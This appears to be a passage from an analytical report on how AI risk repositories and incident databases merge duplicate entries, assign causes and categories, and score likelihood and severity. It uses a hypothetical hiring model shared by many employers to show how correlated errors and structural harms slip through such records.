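The software kept the longer text in each pair. This left 3,588 mentions, but a check showed the software had been only partly effective. One researcher therefore went through the risks by hand and a second checked the deletions, which removed another 725 entries. They took care to keep specific versions of general risks, so an entry about a particular dialect isn't merged into "performs poorly on unfamiliar data".

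The combination of tests explains some of what the software missed. If two developers describe the same harm in quite different words, their descriptions will fail the wording test, however close their meaning. Slattery and colleagues describe this as a general problem with writing about AI risk, where people use different words for the same concern and the same word for different problems.

### When nobody merges

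The team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository sorted the entries and left the repeats in place. Five researchers copied each risk's name, description and page number into a spreadsheet, keeping the categories used in the original documents. The paper describes no step for merging equivalent risks across documents, and the sources suggest there wasn't one. They include three taxonomies that Laura Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the first two cover the same 13 of the repository's 24 subdomains.

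Repetition can also occur within a document, because the researchers extracted both categories and subcategories. "Privacy risks" and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" can both be entries. The 2025 version's total of 1,612 entries from 65 documents also includes 87 that the team set aside during coding because they did not fit its definition of a risk. The later total of 1,725 is also best read as the number of items in the source documents, since nobody knows how many different risks they describe.

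### What a count of entries measures

For each subdomain, Slattery and colleagues publish its share of all entries and the share of documents that mention it. The table gives both figures from the 2025 version. The last column is an estimate from the rounded percentages, the roughly 1,400 entries that the team could classify by domain, and the 63 documents that contained at least one of them.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries | Entries per document that mentions it |
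|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% | About 2 |
| Compromise of privacy | 59% | 5% | About 2 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% | About 5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% | Between 1 and 2 |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% | About 14 |

Privacy appears in nearly twice as many documents as toxic content but has fewer entries. One likely reason is that toxic content divides easily into kinds that can be listed separately, such as hate speech, extremism and profanity. Competitive dynamics, such as a race between AI developers, are harder to divide. The 13 or so documents that mention them average fewer than two entries each on the subject, perhaps only because their authors thought one was enough.

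A few sources can greatly change a count, as with multi-agent risks. Only about three documents covered these risks in 2025 (the share of documents had risen to 7% by the 2026 version). One of the three, a report by Hammond and colleagues, is entirely about them. The MIT team's summary of multi-agent risks draws heavily on that report and lists three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven contributing factors, such as network effects and selection pressures. If each had its own entry, there would be ten. So although competitive dynamics appear in about four times as many documents, multi-agent risks have more than twice as many entries.

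The report also fits awkwardly with the team's rule against documents on a single category of risk, since it covers one of the 24 subdomains according to the team's own table. It was included because an expert recommended it. The rule is evidently less strict than it looks, which is good for writing on structural harm. But if an expert had recommended an equally detailed taxonomy of AI races, and the team had accepted that too, competitive dynamics might now have as many entries as multi-agent risks, even though the danger from AI races would be the same.

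The repository's growth shows the same effect on a larger scale. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), its releases added the following:

| Release | Documents added | Entries added | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | About 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | About 300 | About 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | About 600 | About 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | About 200 | About 22 |

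After the April 2025 release, nine of the repository's 65 documents supplied more than a third of its entries. These are presumably the last nine in its numbering, which include IBM's atlas and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). *Risk Sources* is a long catalogue of sources of risk and ways to manage them, compiled for people who write safety standards. Fine divisions are useful for that purpose, since two sources of risk may need different safeguards. In a count of entries, however, each division counts as much as a whole category in a shorter framework.

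The share of documents is harder for one source to distort, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as a long chapter and counts Weidinger and colleagues three times. Neither figure is meant to measure importance, and Slattery and colleagues state that they don't argue in the repository that some risks matter more than others.

Counting entries doesn't always put structural harms at a disadvantage. Multi-agent risks, which are among the most structural risks, do better by entries than by documents. Competitive dynamics do badly on both measures, ranking 20th of the 24 subdomains even by share of documents. The way authors divide the subject can explain some of the shortage of entries, but many authors didn't mention it at all.

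Atherton and McGregor warn that a company may have a high incident count because it sells many products or because editors have used a tag too freely. Merging two records for the same company can also change its total without any new harm. Atherton and McGregor advise against treating incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven for self-driving cars.

### One scandal or thousands of families

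If editors merge too many entries, a harm that happened ten thousand times can look as if it happened once. Splitting entries too much can hide a common cause, so that ten thousand related harms look like separate cases of bad luck.

Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case that editors could record either as one umbrella event or as a separate incident for each family harmed. The AI Incident Database has a single record, Incident 101. This makes the common cause clear, since the families were dealing with the same authorities, and it is probably how an investigator would want to approach the case. But the scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and in a count of incidents it counts the same as Incident 18, in which Google's image search showed a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO".

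If the editors had instead created a record for each family, the Dutch records would have outnumbered all the others many times over, since the database had 869 incidents in January 2025. A chart of AI incidents by country would have shown mainly the Netherlands, and a chart by sector mainly benefits administration. The scale of the harm would have been obvious, but its cause would have been harder to see, because each record would have described one family's false accusation and debt. Readers would have learned that thousands of others had the same experience only if the editors repeated the background each time.

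Splitting the record by family would also make the entries harder to justify. The algorithm was only part of the reason for the accusations, so some families' cases might fail the but-for test, and many others would have no public account to check. A database with one incident per family could therefore cover fewer victims than the single record does.

Variants could record individual families' cases while keeping Incident 101 as the umbrella. The cases seem to meet all three conditions for variants, so well-documented families could be listed as 101.1, 101.2 and so on. Each family's case would still need a source, and a researcher who counts only the main incidents would still count one. The number of people harmed would show the scale more simply. Editors can put it in the description, but it isn't among the standard fields that Atherton and McGregor list.

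In practice, whether similar events get one entry or several often depends on what journalists and officials choose to publish. Paeth and colleagues note that the database has separate entries for crashes involving the same models of self-driving or partly automated car. Keeping some of these separate makes sense because they have different causes, such as sudden braking on a motorway or a misread sign. Other reports group crashes together without enough technical detail to separate them. Incident 711, for example, is a single entry about a US regulator's new investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

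### The hiring model under each rule

The two hundred employers' own registers, which nobody reads together, are an extreme case of splitting.

In the AI Incident Database, the count would depend largely on how the rejections were reported. Atherton and McGregor allow an incident to concern an identifiable cohort, so an investigation that traced the rejections of a particular group of applicants to the vendor's model could become one incident with many deployers. That record would show the common cause but count only once. If reports covered each employer separately, editors might create two hundred incidents, or one incident and 199 variants. A researcher could still find them all through the hiring model's tag if the reports named the model. If they named only the employers, the link would be missing and the cases couldn't qualify as variants.

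The emergent part of the harm would not show up in the number of entries under any of these arrangements. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 2% of its qualified applicants. There would be about 2,000 wrongful rejections whether or not the employers share a model.

If the employers use different methods and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is 0.02 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. About 1,830 people receive at least one wrongful rejection, and most of them receive only one. If the employers instead share a model that gives the same person the same answer everywhere, the chance of wrongful rejection by all ten is 2%. The 2,000 wrongful rejections then fall on 200 people, each of whom loses all ten jobs.

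Counting rejections can't distinguish these two situations. Counting people harmed is worse, because it makes the shared model look safer, with 200 victims against about 1,830 in the other situation. The important difference is that the shared model's rejections fall on the same people, and a list can record that only if someone describes it in an entry or links the rejections person by person.

Automatic merging could remove even a good description. One entry might say that a model "wrongly rejects qualified applicants", and another that it "wrongly rejects the same qualified applicants at every employer". These are close in wording and meaning, so software like that behind the AI Model Risk Catalog might well treat them as duplicates. The rule of keeping the longer text would preserve the second entry here, but it might preserve the first instead if that entry also listed the types of job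 affected.

### What duplicates are good for

Keeping entries separate is the safest way to avoid such losses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative links every entry in its repository to the source paper, with quotations and page numbers, so anyone who suspects that "privacy" means different things in two papers can compare them. In a merged list, someone has already made that judgement, and readers can't reverse it unless the original entries are kept.

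Repeats also show how often people raise a concern, so Rao and colleagues returned to all 37,401 mentions when they compared developers' concerns with researchers' and with recorded incidents. They reasoned that the same risk or harm can also appear more than once in the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database. This is true of the repository, but the incident database had already grouped its reports into incidents, and Rao and colleagues classified the incidents. Their comparison therefore mixes merged and unmerged counts.

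Duplicates can be evidence of a shared cause. Rao and colleagues suspect that many developers adapt an existing foundation model (a general model on which others build) and reuse its risk section. If so, a thousand identical sections may mean that a thousand models have inherited the same weakness. That would matter a good deal to anyone looking for multi-actor harm, but keeping only the most downloaded card removes the evidence. The evidence is weak, though, because a developer can copy a risk section without checking whether it applies, and 52,983 of the sections were just the unfilled template.

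Keeping every entry makes the list hard to use. A company that uses the MIT repository as a checklist will encounter the same risk repeatedly, and may give more attention to the risks that appear most often.

The mappings in *AI Risk Atlas* avoid some of this because they leave each list's entries unchanged. Users can group equivalent risks for one purpose and separate them for another. Employers could similarly add the vendor's name and the model's version to their rows about the hiring model. Each employer would keep its own row, and a regulator with access to the registers could see that two hundred rows referred to the same product.

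## How causes and categories are assigned

The labels on a register entry usually record the harm's cause and type, so that readers can find the entry and compare it with others. A lost laptop is easy to label, but a structural harm has several causes, and its effects often belong under several headings. How well a register describes a structural harm therefore depends largely on how many labels an entry may have and whether the register can record how the causes relate to each other.

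### How the MIT team codes an entry

The MIT repository has two classification schemes because Slattery and colleagues found two kinds of list in the literature. Some lists sorted risks by how they come about, under headings such as "diffusion of responsibility". Others sorted them by specific hazard, such as noisy training data. One scheme couldn't cover both, so the team built a Causal Taxonomy and a Domain Taxonomy and applied both to the same entries.

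For each entry, a reviewer reads the risk as the source document words it, without trying to infer what the writers meant, and then chooses:

1. one *entity* as the main cause (human, AI or other);
2. one *intent* (intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one, or other);
3. one *timing* (before deployment, after deployment or other);
4. one domain and, usually, one of its subdomains.

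The reviewer chooses "Other" when an entry fits more than one level of a causal variable or when its source is too vague to classify. For example, generative models consume energy during both training and use, so the timing of that entry is "Other". The domains have no "Other" option, and the reviewer puts an entry that fits several domains in the one they find most relevant. Slattery and colleagues accept that the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could go under either misinformation or malicious use.

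Slattery and colleagues list as a limitation that only one reviewer coded each entry, though the team discussed some of them. They also describe a drawback of following the source's wording. People who write about bias often hold developers responsible for it but write sentences that begin "the model generates", so the reviewer has to choose AI as the entity. This may explain much of the result for unfair discrimination, where reviewers coded AI as the cause in 70% of entries and humans in 15%.

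### What the entity codes show

The table lists the entity codes for some subdomains in the 2025 version. The last column is estimated from the percentages.

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other | Entries, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 29% | 26% | 45% | 40 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 28% | 44% | 28% | 20 |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 70% | 24% | 45 |
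| Power centralisation | 72% | 4% | 23% | 45 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68% | 11% | 21% | 20 |
| *All coded entries* | *39%* | *41%* | *20%* | *1,390* |
| False or misleading information | 2% | 90% | 7% | 40 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 7% | 91% | 2% | 55 |

"Other" is most common for loss of human agency. That makes sense because the harm usually requires both a person who hands over decisions and a system that makes them.

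The two subdomains on misinformation cover similar subjects, but reviewers assign their causes differently. In one, an AI system produces a false statement, and reviewers nearly always name the AI as the cause. In the other, many statements together weaken people's shared sense of what is true, and reviewers list the cause as "Other" for 28% of entries, four times the share in the first. This suggests that a collective harm is harder to attribute to one entity, though the 28% is only about five entries.

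Competitive dynamics and multi-agent risks are barely above the average in the "Other" column, which suggests that structural harms do not generally end up there. This seems to be because the entity code records what kind of thing acted but not how many acted. A race between ten companies is coded "human" because humans run all of them, and a flash crash caused by AI trading algorithms setting each other off would probably be coded "AI".

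The codes therefore oversimplify causes in two ways. When people and AI systems produce a harm together, the reviewer chooses "Other", which at least shows readers that the cause wasn't simple, although they can't tell whether it means "both" or "unclear". When many actors of the same kind produce a harm, the entry gets the same definite code as a lone fraudster or a single faulty chatbot. This is arguably worse, because nothing prompts the reader to look further. Humans do cause competitive dynamics, for example, but the same code would apply if the problem were a few careless engineers.

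Slattery and colleagues present the codes as a description of how the literature attributes risks and don't claim to have established the causes. Even as a description, some of the figures rest on very little evidence. Most of the multi-agent entries probably come from the report by Hammond and colleagues, so the "70% AI" figure may largely reflect that report's wording.

The other two variables, intent and timing, also fit structural harms poorly. Reviewers coded 42% of the entries on competitive dynamics as intentional and another 42% as unintentional. Both codes are defensible, since each company means to compete and none means to make the whole industry less safe, but an entry can have only one. Reviewers coded the timing of 53% of the same entries as "Other". The timing code also refers to a stage in an AI system's life, so a gradual harm that builds up over ten years of use and a sudden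 one on the first afternoon are both coded as "post-deployment".

### The missing "environment" code

The Causal Taxonomy once had more options. The MIT team started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous. He distinguished dangers that arise within the system from those with one of three external causes: people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, and the environment.

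Slattery and colleagues explain in an appendix that their coding scheme originally had separate codes for "both" and "unclear", and treated "environmental" as a kind of intent. The environmental code covered risks that arise from the environment "without an intentional actor". Their example was that AI might have unexpected negative effects "because of complexity", which is close to what this report calls emergent harm.

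Three members of the team tried out this version and found "cause" too broad to code. In practice they had been recording which actor the source focused on, so they replaced "cause" with "actor". They also moved "environmental" to the new variable, because they had only ever used it when there was no actor. After a second trial, the team cut every variable to three levels, on the grounds that most clearly described risks fitted one of the two main ones. "Environmental" disappeared into "Other", as "both" did. (The name "actor" went too, after an expert objected that it confused agents with tools. People use guns to kill, but a gun isn't an actor.)

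The team tried and then dropped the two codes that would have suited structural harm best. This matters less than it might seem, because Yampolskiy used "environment" to mean factors outside the AI system's control and wasn't writing about markets or incentives in particular. Merging codes that reviewers rarely need is also ordinary good practice. But a reader who wants to separate harms with no clear actor from harms whose actor is badly described now has to recode the quotations.

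The 2026 version restores part of the distinction. Slattery and colleagues now define "Other" to include risks that arise "from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone", and they acknowledge that many risks do. "Other" makes up 21% of that version's coded entries. But the definition still includes ambiguous and unspecified causes, and it doesn't mention interaction among humans or among AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website still describes "Other" as "some other reason or ambiguous".

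"Other" is rarely used when the same codes are applied to real events. The AI Incident Database publishes software-generated MIT classifications for 988 incidents. The entity is AI in 699, human in 281 and "Other" in eight, so filtering for "Other" to find harms from interaction returns just eight records. Incidents may have clearer causes than risks do, since editors admit them only if they can identify an event and a system. The software may instead have assigned a definite cause where a person would have hesitated. The totals are compatible with both explanations.

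### Observable harm and direct links

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a framework that starts from the harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed it while annotating about 100 records from the AI Incident Database. An AI harm in this framework has four elements: an entity that suffers, a harm or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

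Each harm is either tangible or intangible. A third party can observe a tangible harm as it happens, verify it afterwards and judge it with certainty. Examples are a broken arm and a loss of income. Intangible harms include psychological harm and loss of trust. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. A bystander could see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which might occur without tears.

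Tangible and intangible harms are separated because reasonable people often disagree about whether an intangible harm has happened. Records of tangible harm are therefore more consistent, and different organisations can combine them more easily. An analyst who wants clean data will probably begin with the tangible harms and may never get to intangible ones, such as a decline in public trust.

The distinction doesn't disadvantage every diffuse harm, though. The phone company's small overcharges, for example, are a tangible harm because anyone with the billing records can verify the financial loss. But in 2023 the framework had no way to record how far a harm had spread. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add spread and severity in later versions.

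The rule about direct links is a bigger obstacle. Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events from the AI to the harm, and it isn't enough for the AI to be part of a larger system that caused the harm. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's missile-tracking example, the chain from the software to the war runs through two governments' fears about each other, and a coder probably wouldn't call that direct.

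The framework is more flexible about outcomes. One incident can involve several harms, and an intangible harm can lead to a tangible one, as when psychological harm results in medical bills. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the families' debts were a tangible financial loss and the algorithm's disproportionate accusations against immigrant families were a further harm.

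### Recording roles

The AI Incident Database records who played which role, so it doesn't have to choose one cause. Atherton and McGregor describe four fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems. Each field can hold several names, and the guide allows for responsibility shared among developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users. An entry can therefore name every actor involved in a harm, provided that each of them built, used or suffered from the AI.

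That condition leaves out anyone who only shaped the incentives. The rival companies that Uber's engineers worried about didn't develop or deploy the car that crashed, so none of the four fields covers them.

The fields also do not record how the parties are connected. Five deployers listed in one record may have worked together, one after another, or without knowing of each other. The website shows which entities appear in the same incidents, but Atherton and McGregor warn that this is not evidence of partnership or control. Editors can enter an explicit relationship between two entities, but these entries are much rarer. Even an explicit relationship would only connect two organisations, not show that one event led to another.

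### Storing relations

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, which software can search. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* presents two that work together. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 kinds of thing and 61 kinds of relation. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including 44 sources of risk and 20 controls.

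In AIRO, an AI system has a risk, and the risk has a source, a consequence and an impact. The consequence is the direct outcome for somebody's objectives, and the impact is what that outcome does to individuals, groups, society or the environment. AIRO separates the two because risk standards tend to cover harm to the organisation, while the EU AI Act addresses people's health, safety and rights. A control can apply at any point in the chain.

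One of the worked cases is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether an abuser will attack the same victim again. The victim answers a questionnaire, and the resulting score influences whether she gets police protection. Some questions were ambiguous, which could make the score inaccurate. Officers could raise a score, but an external audit found that they mostly trusted the system despite warning signs.

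An MIT reviewer would have to assign this harm to a single entity, most likely "Other", because the harm required both a bad score and an officer who believed it. With AIRO, an analyst can enter the ambiguous questions and the officers' over-reliance as separate sources, then link them to the loss of protection and the victim's injuries that followed. The analyst can also attach the power to raise scores as a control, so that a reader can see why it failed.

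AIRO could represent some structural harms as well. Its definition of a risk source allows for sources that act only in combination. The relation that attaches a risk to a system has no formal restriction on what may have the risk, so in principle an analyst could attach one to a whole market. (This would stretch AIRO's definition of risk, which refers to "an AI system".)

There is little evidence so far that anyone uses it this way. The demonstration covers three cases, one of them invented, and each concerns a single system. The two real cases also had to have detailed public documentation, which structural harms often lack. Of the 63 works found to cite the original AIRO paper, 22 reused the ontology, including IBM's tools for its risk atlas. Eight of the 58 works found to cite VAIR reused it. An ontology can also record only what somebody already knows, so if nobody has worked out that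 competition is making companies test less, nobody can enter that link.

### The hiring model under two schemes

Suppose that a source document contains this risk: "A screening model used by many employers rejects the same qualified applicants at each of them."

Under MIT's scheme, the entity is probably AI, because the model rejects the applicants. If the document had been worded "employers' reliance on one vendor shuts qualified applicants out of an industry", the entity would probably be human, although the harm is the same. The intent is unintentional and the timing is post-deployment.

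The domain is less obvious. Unfair discrimination is a poor fit because the model doesn't sort people by race, gender or anything similar. Multi-agent risks is also a poor fit because two hundred copies of one model don't interact. That leaves "lack of capability or robustness" as the most likely choice. The entry then has the same codes as one about a single employer with an inaccurate screening tool. Its description still mentions the other employers, but a search by category won't distinguish the two entries.

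In AIRO, the same risk could look like this:

- **Provider:** the vendor.
- **Deployers:** the two hundred employers.
- **People subject to the system:** job applicants.
- **Risk sources:** the model's errors, and its use by many employers at once.
- **Risk:** the same qualified people are rejected again and again.
- **Consequence:** employers lose candidates whom they would have wanted.
- **Impact:** some applicants can't find work in the industry.
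- **Control:** employers use different screening methods.

If VAIR has no term for shared use of one model, the analyst can add it. Anyone could then search for other risks with the same source, such as banks that all rely on one credit model. But this version assumes the analyst knows about all two hundred employers. An employer filling in the same fields would list one deployer and might well leave out the second risk source.

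### The case for one code per entry

The main reason to restrict each entry to one code is that the results are easy to use. The shares add up to 100%, and each entry counts once however many things its source mentions. Slattery and colleagues suggest that a reader could filter for discrimination risks and then compare intentional ones with unintentional ones. A web of sources and consequences is much harder to summarise, and building one for 1,725 entries would take far longer than choosing from a few menus.

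Simple, exclusive codes may also be more consistent, because coders have fewer ways to disagree, but causes are hard to code consistently in any case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, measured agreement between coders on a random sample of 150 using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement on the codes for how the system failed was below the usual threshold of 0.80, so the study treats findings based on them as provisional. Nobody can measure agreement on the published MIT codes, because each entry had only one reviewer.

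Categories can be mutually exclusive even if an entry has several labels. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies 118 reports of failures by AI coding assistants. Its final categories are mutually exclusive (their definitions don't overlap), but a report can have several labels because many of the incidents involved more than one failure. For example, a coding assistant can get stuck in an endless loop and also delete a file in one session.

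*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, adapts MIT's scheme so that an incident can have several domain labels but only one cause. The cause must be one of eight types, which combine human or AI, intentional or unintentional, and before or after deployment. There is no "Other" option, so a harm that people and AI systems produced together has to be assigned to either humans or AI. For structural harms, it would make more sense to relax the limit on causes first. Coders could mark one main entity and any others that contributed, and researchers who want shares that add up to 100% could count only the main entities.

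## How likelihood and severity scores handle connected risks

Most public lists of AI risks have no scores. Companies add them when they copy entries from such a list into their own registers and have to decide which to deal with first. They normally score each entry separately, which is a problem if the size of a harm depends on how several risks combine.

### Likelihood times impact

The usual score is likelihood multiplied by impact, as in NIST's row for the lost workstation (0.8 × 0.7 = 56%). If the impact is a sum of money, the product is the expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing £1 million counts as £100,000. Most organisations don't have figures that good, so they sort likelihood and impact into bands, such as "unlikely" or "severe", and look up the combination in a risk matrix, a grid whose cells are coloured green, yellow or red.

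Many risk registers number their likelihood and severity bands and multiply the two numbers. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that these numbers only show the order of the bands. Nobody has established that a "4" for severity is twice as bad as a "2", so a score of 8 has no definite meaning.

The best-known critic of the matrix is the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied the mathematics of these grids and found four limitations:

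- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.
- It can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.
- Its categories are a poor basis for deciding where to spend money.
- Two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because sorting uncertain consequences into bands takes judgement.

One of Cox's examples, which Krisper reproduces, compares two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The small spill is rated "negligible" in severity, so it is a medium risk, while the large one is at least "marginal", so it is a high risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one. The first leak is a small-scale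 example of a diffuse harm. It gets the lower rating because the assessor judges severity one spill at a time, and using the weekly total would correct the order.

Cox's most striking result concerns lists on which the more likely risks tend to be less severe. In a matrix that divides likelihood and severity into two bands each at 0.5, a risk is "high" if both scores fall in the upper band, "low" if both fall in the lower band, and "medium" otherwise.

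| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

Risk B is the largest of the three and has the lowest rating. In each row, likelihood and impact add up to 0.75. Any such risk rated "medium" has a product below 0.125, and any rated "low" has a product of at least 0.125. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk on this list would be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox therefore calls matrices "worse than useless" for such lists. According to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, lists like this are quite common because many organisations face a mixture of frequent small risks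 and rare large ones. An AI company's register could easily contain the same mixture, with a chatbot's daily mistakes in one row and a catastrophic misuse in another.

Cox also worked out which colourings of a matrix are consistent. He required that every red risk be larger than every green one, that a small change not turn a green risk red without passing through yellow, and that risks of equal size have the same colour as far as possible. With three colours and a three-by-three grid, only one arrangement meets these conditions. The lowest likelihood band and the lowest impact band are entirely green, the cell with the highest likelihood and impact is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A consistent matrix therefore always puts a harm in the lowest impact band in green, even if the harm is certain. That is reasonable if the assessor has added up the harm to everyone, but if the assessor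 has scored the harm to one person, a diffuse harm will stay green however many people it affects.

### Replies to Cox

Practitioners have objected that careful organisations don't use matrices the way Cox describes. In a comment under the blog post, Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, argued that likelihood and impact are ranges of possible values and that nobody should multiply them as single numbers. His programme defined each band in engineering terms and had a board discuss every risk. The blogger agreed, but replied that Cox's results still apply wherever people define risk as likelihood times impact, which is common. Other defenders value the matrix mainly as an aid to workshop discussion, where arguing over where to place a risk may be more useful than the rating.

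These points are fair, but they apply more to good practice than to usual practice. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reported that most of the oil and gas papers in a review had coloured their matrices inconsistently. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found, in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, that matrices did not always communicate risk better than text. Readers understood matrices better when the labels reflected the unequal steps between bands. Cox himself advises caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind a matrix, while Krisper would drop matrices altogether.

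Taggart and Wilke (2025) try to repair the method in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, which sets out a way to derive graded warnings from probabilistic forecasts and to check afterwards how good the warnings were. This suits weather forecasting because forecasters soon find out whether a storm came. But a company that rates the likelihood of "AI weakens public trust" at 3 out of 5 will probably never find out whether that score was right.

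The points above all concern the quality of individual scores. The correlation in Cox's 2008 result is between the likelihood and impact of the risks on a list, not between different risks. Even perfect scores for each risk would not show whether two risks tend to occur together or affect the same people.

### The same score for different harms

In the hiring example, sharing a model concentrates wrongful rejections on the same people without changing the total. Real employers are more likely to share models only in part. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 5% of them. The table compares ten unrelated models, one shared model, and three cases in between.

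| Models in use | Wrongful rejections | People wrongly rejected at least once | People shut out by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models | 50,000 | About 40,100 | Practically none |
| Five unrelated models, two employers each | 50,000 | About 22,600 | Practically none |
| Two unrelated models, five employers each | 50,000 | 9,750 | 250 |
| One model for all ten | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
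| Ten models with a common blind spot | 50,000 | About 34,500 | 1,000 |

With five models, an applicant rejected by one employer is also rejected by the other employer that uses the same model, but the applicant still has five separate chances. The chance of failing all five is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 in 100,000. Some sharing therefore shuts almost no one out completely, and the number of people shut out rises steeply only when very few independent models remain.

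In the last row, every employer has a different model, but all ten models reject the same 1,000 people, perhaps because of an unusual career break, and otherwise make unrelated mistakes. Those 1,000 people have no chance with any employer, but a regulator who counted ten vendors might conclude that applicants were safer than under the five-model arrangement.

Every employer's register would have the same row and the same score in all five cases, so a regulator who added up the scores from all ten registers would get the same total each time. The registers don't record how far the ten groups of rejected people overlap.

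For two employers, the missing information is a single number. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ both make a mistake as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The error rates alone fix only a range. With rates of 10% and 5%, both models err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but they could do so up to 5% of the time. Two employers in the hiring example would jointly reject 250 people if their errors were independent and about 1,500 if *ρ* were 0.26. A register has fields for *p*₁ and *p*₂, usually in separate companies' files, and none for *ρ*.

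### Do real models make the same mistakes?

Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers an "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop. A single fault in the algorithm could affect everyone at once, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do damage even without one. If two employers rank candidates with the same algorithm, the second to hire takes the next name from a list with the same mistakes. It might do better with a less accurate method of its own, because that method would make different mistakes. A shared algorithm can therefore be the best choice for each employer and still lead to worse hiring overall.

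*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether shared components lead to shared outcomes. On standard fairness tests, models trained on the same data more often failed the same individuals. Results were mixed for different systems built on one foundation model, and much depended on how developers adapted it. Knowing that two companies share a supplier is therefore not enough to tell how much their errors overlap.

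Commercial systems share errors, at least in older tests. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined eleven datasets of images, speech and text, each classified by three companies' systems. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same item more often than they would have by chance. On one set of spoken digits, the systems' error rates were about 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

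When one company improved its system, people whom every system had failed accounted for 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix. An employer or vendor could therefore legitimately lower the score in its own register while doing little for the people who most needed a change.

Some of this overlap may occur because certain inputs, such as a mumbled word, are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, arguing that what is hard for one system may be easy for another. For skin images, they also found that dermatologists' diagnoses overlapped even more than the models' did. Shared error therefore isn't unique to AI, and replacing a common model with human experts wouldn't necessarily remove it.

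*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares over 350 language models to test whether buying from different companies reduces shared errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, but also if they were more accurate, even when they came from different companies.

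Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, 20 firms would have left about 0.3% without an interview. With a randomly chosen language model at each firm, around 20% got none. (Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the figure isn't a count of mistakes.)

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the number of providers is a poor guide to how independent their models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate the diversity of a group of models. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors only from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' judgements, and from 0.42 to 0.35 with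 another.

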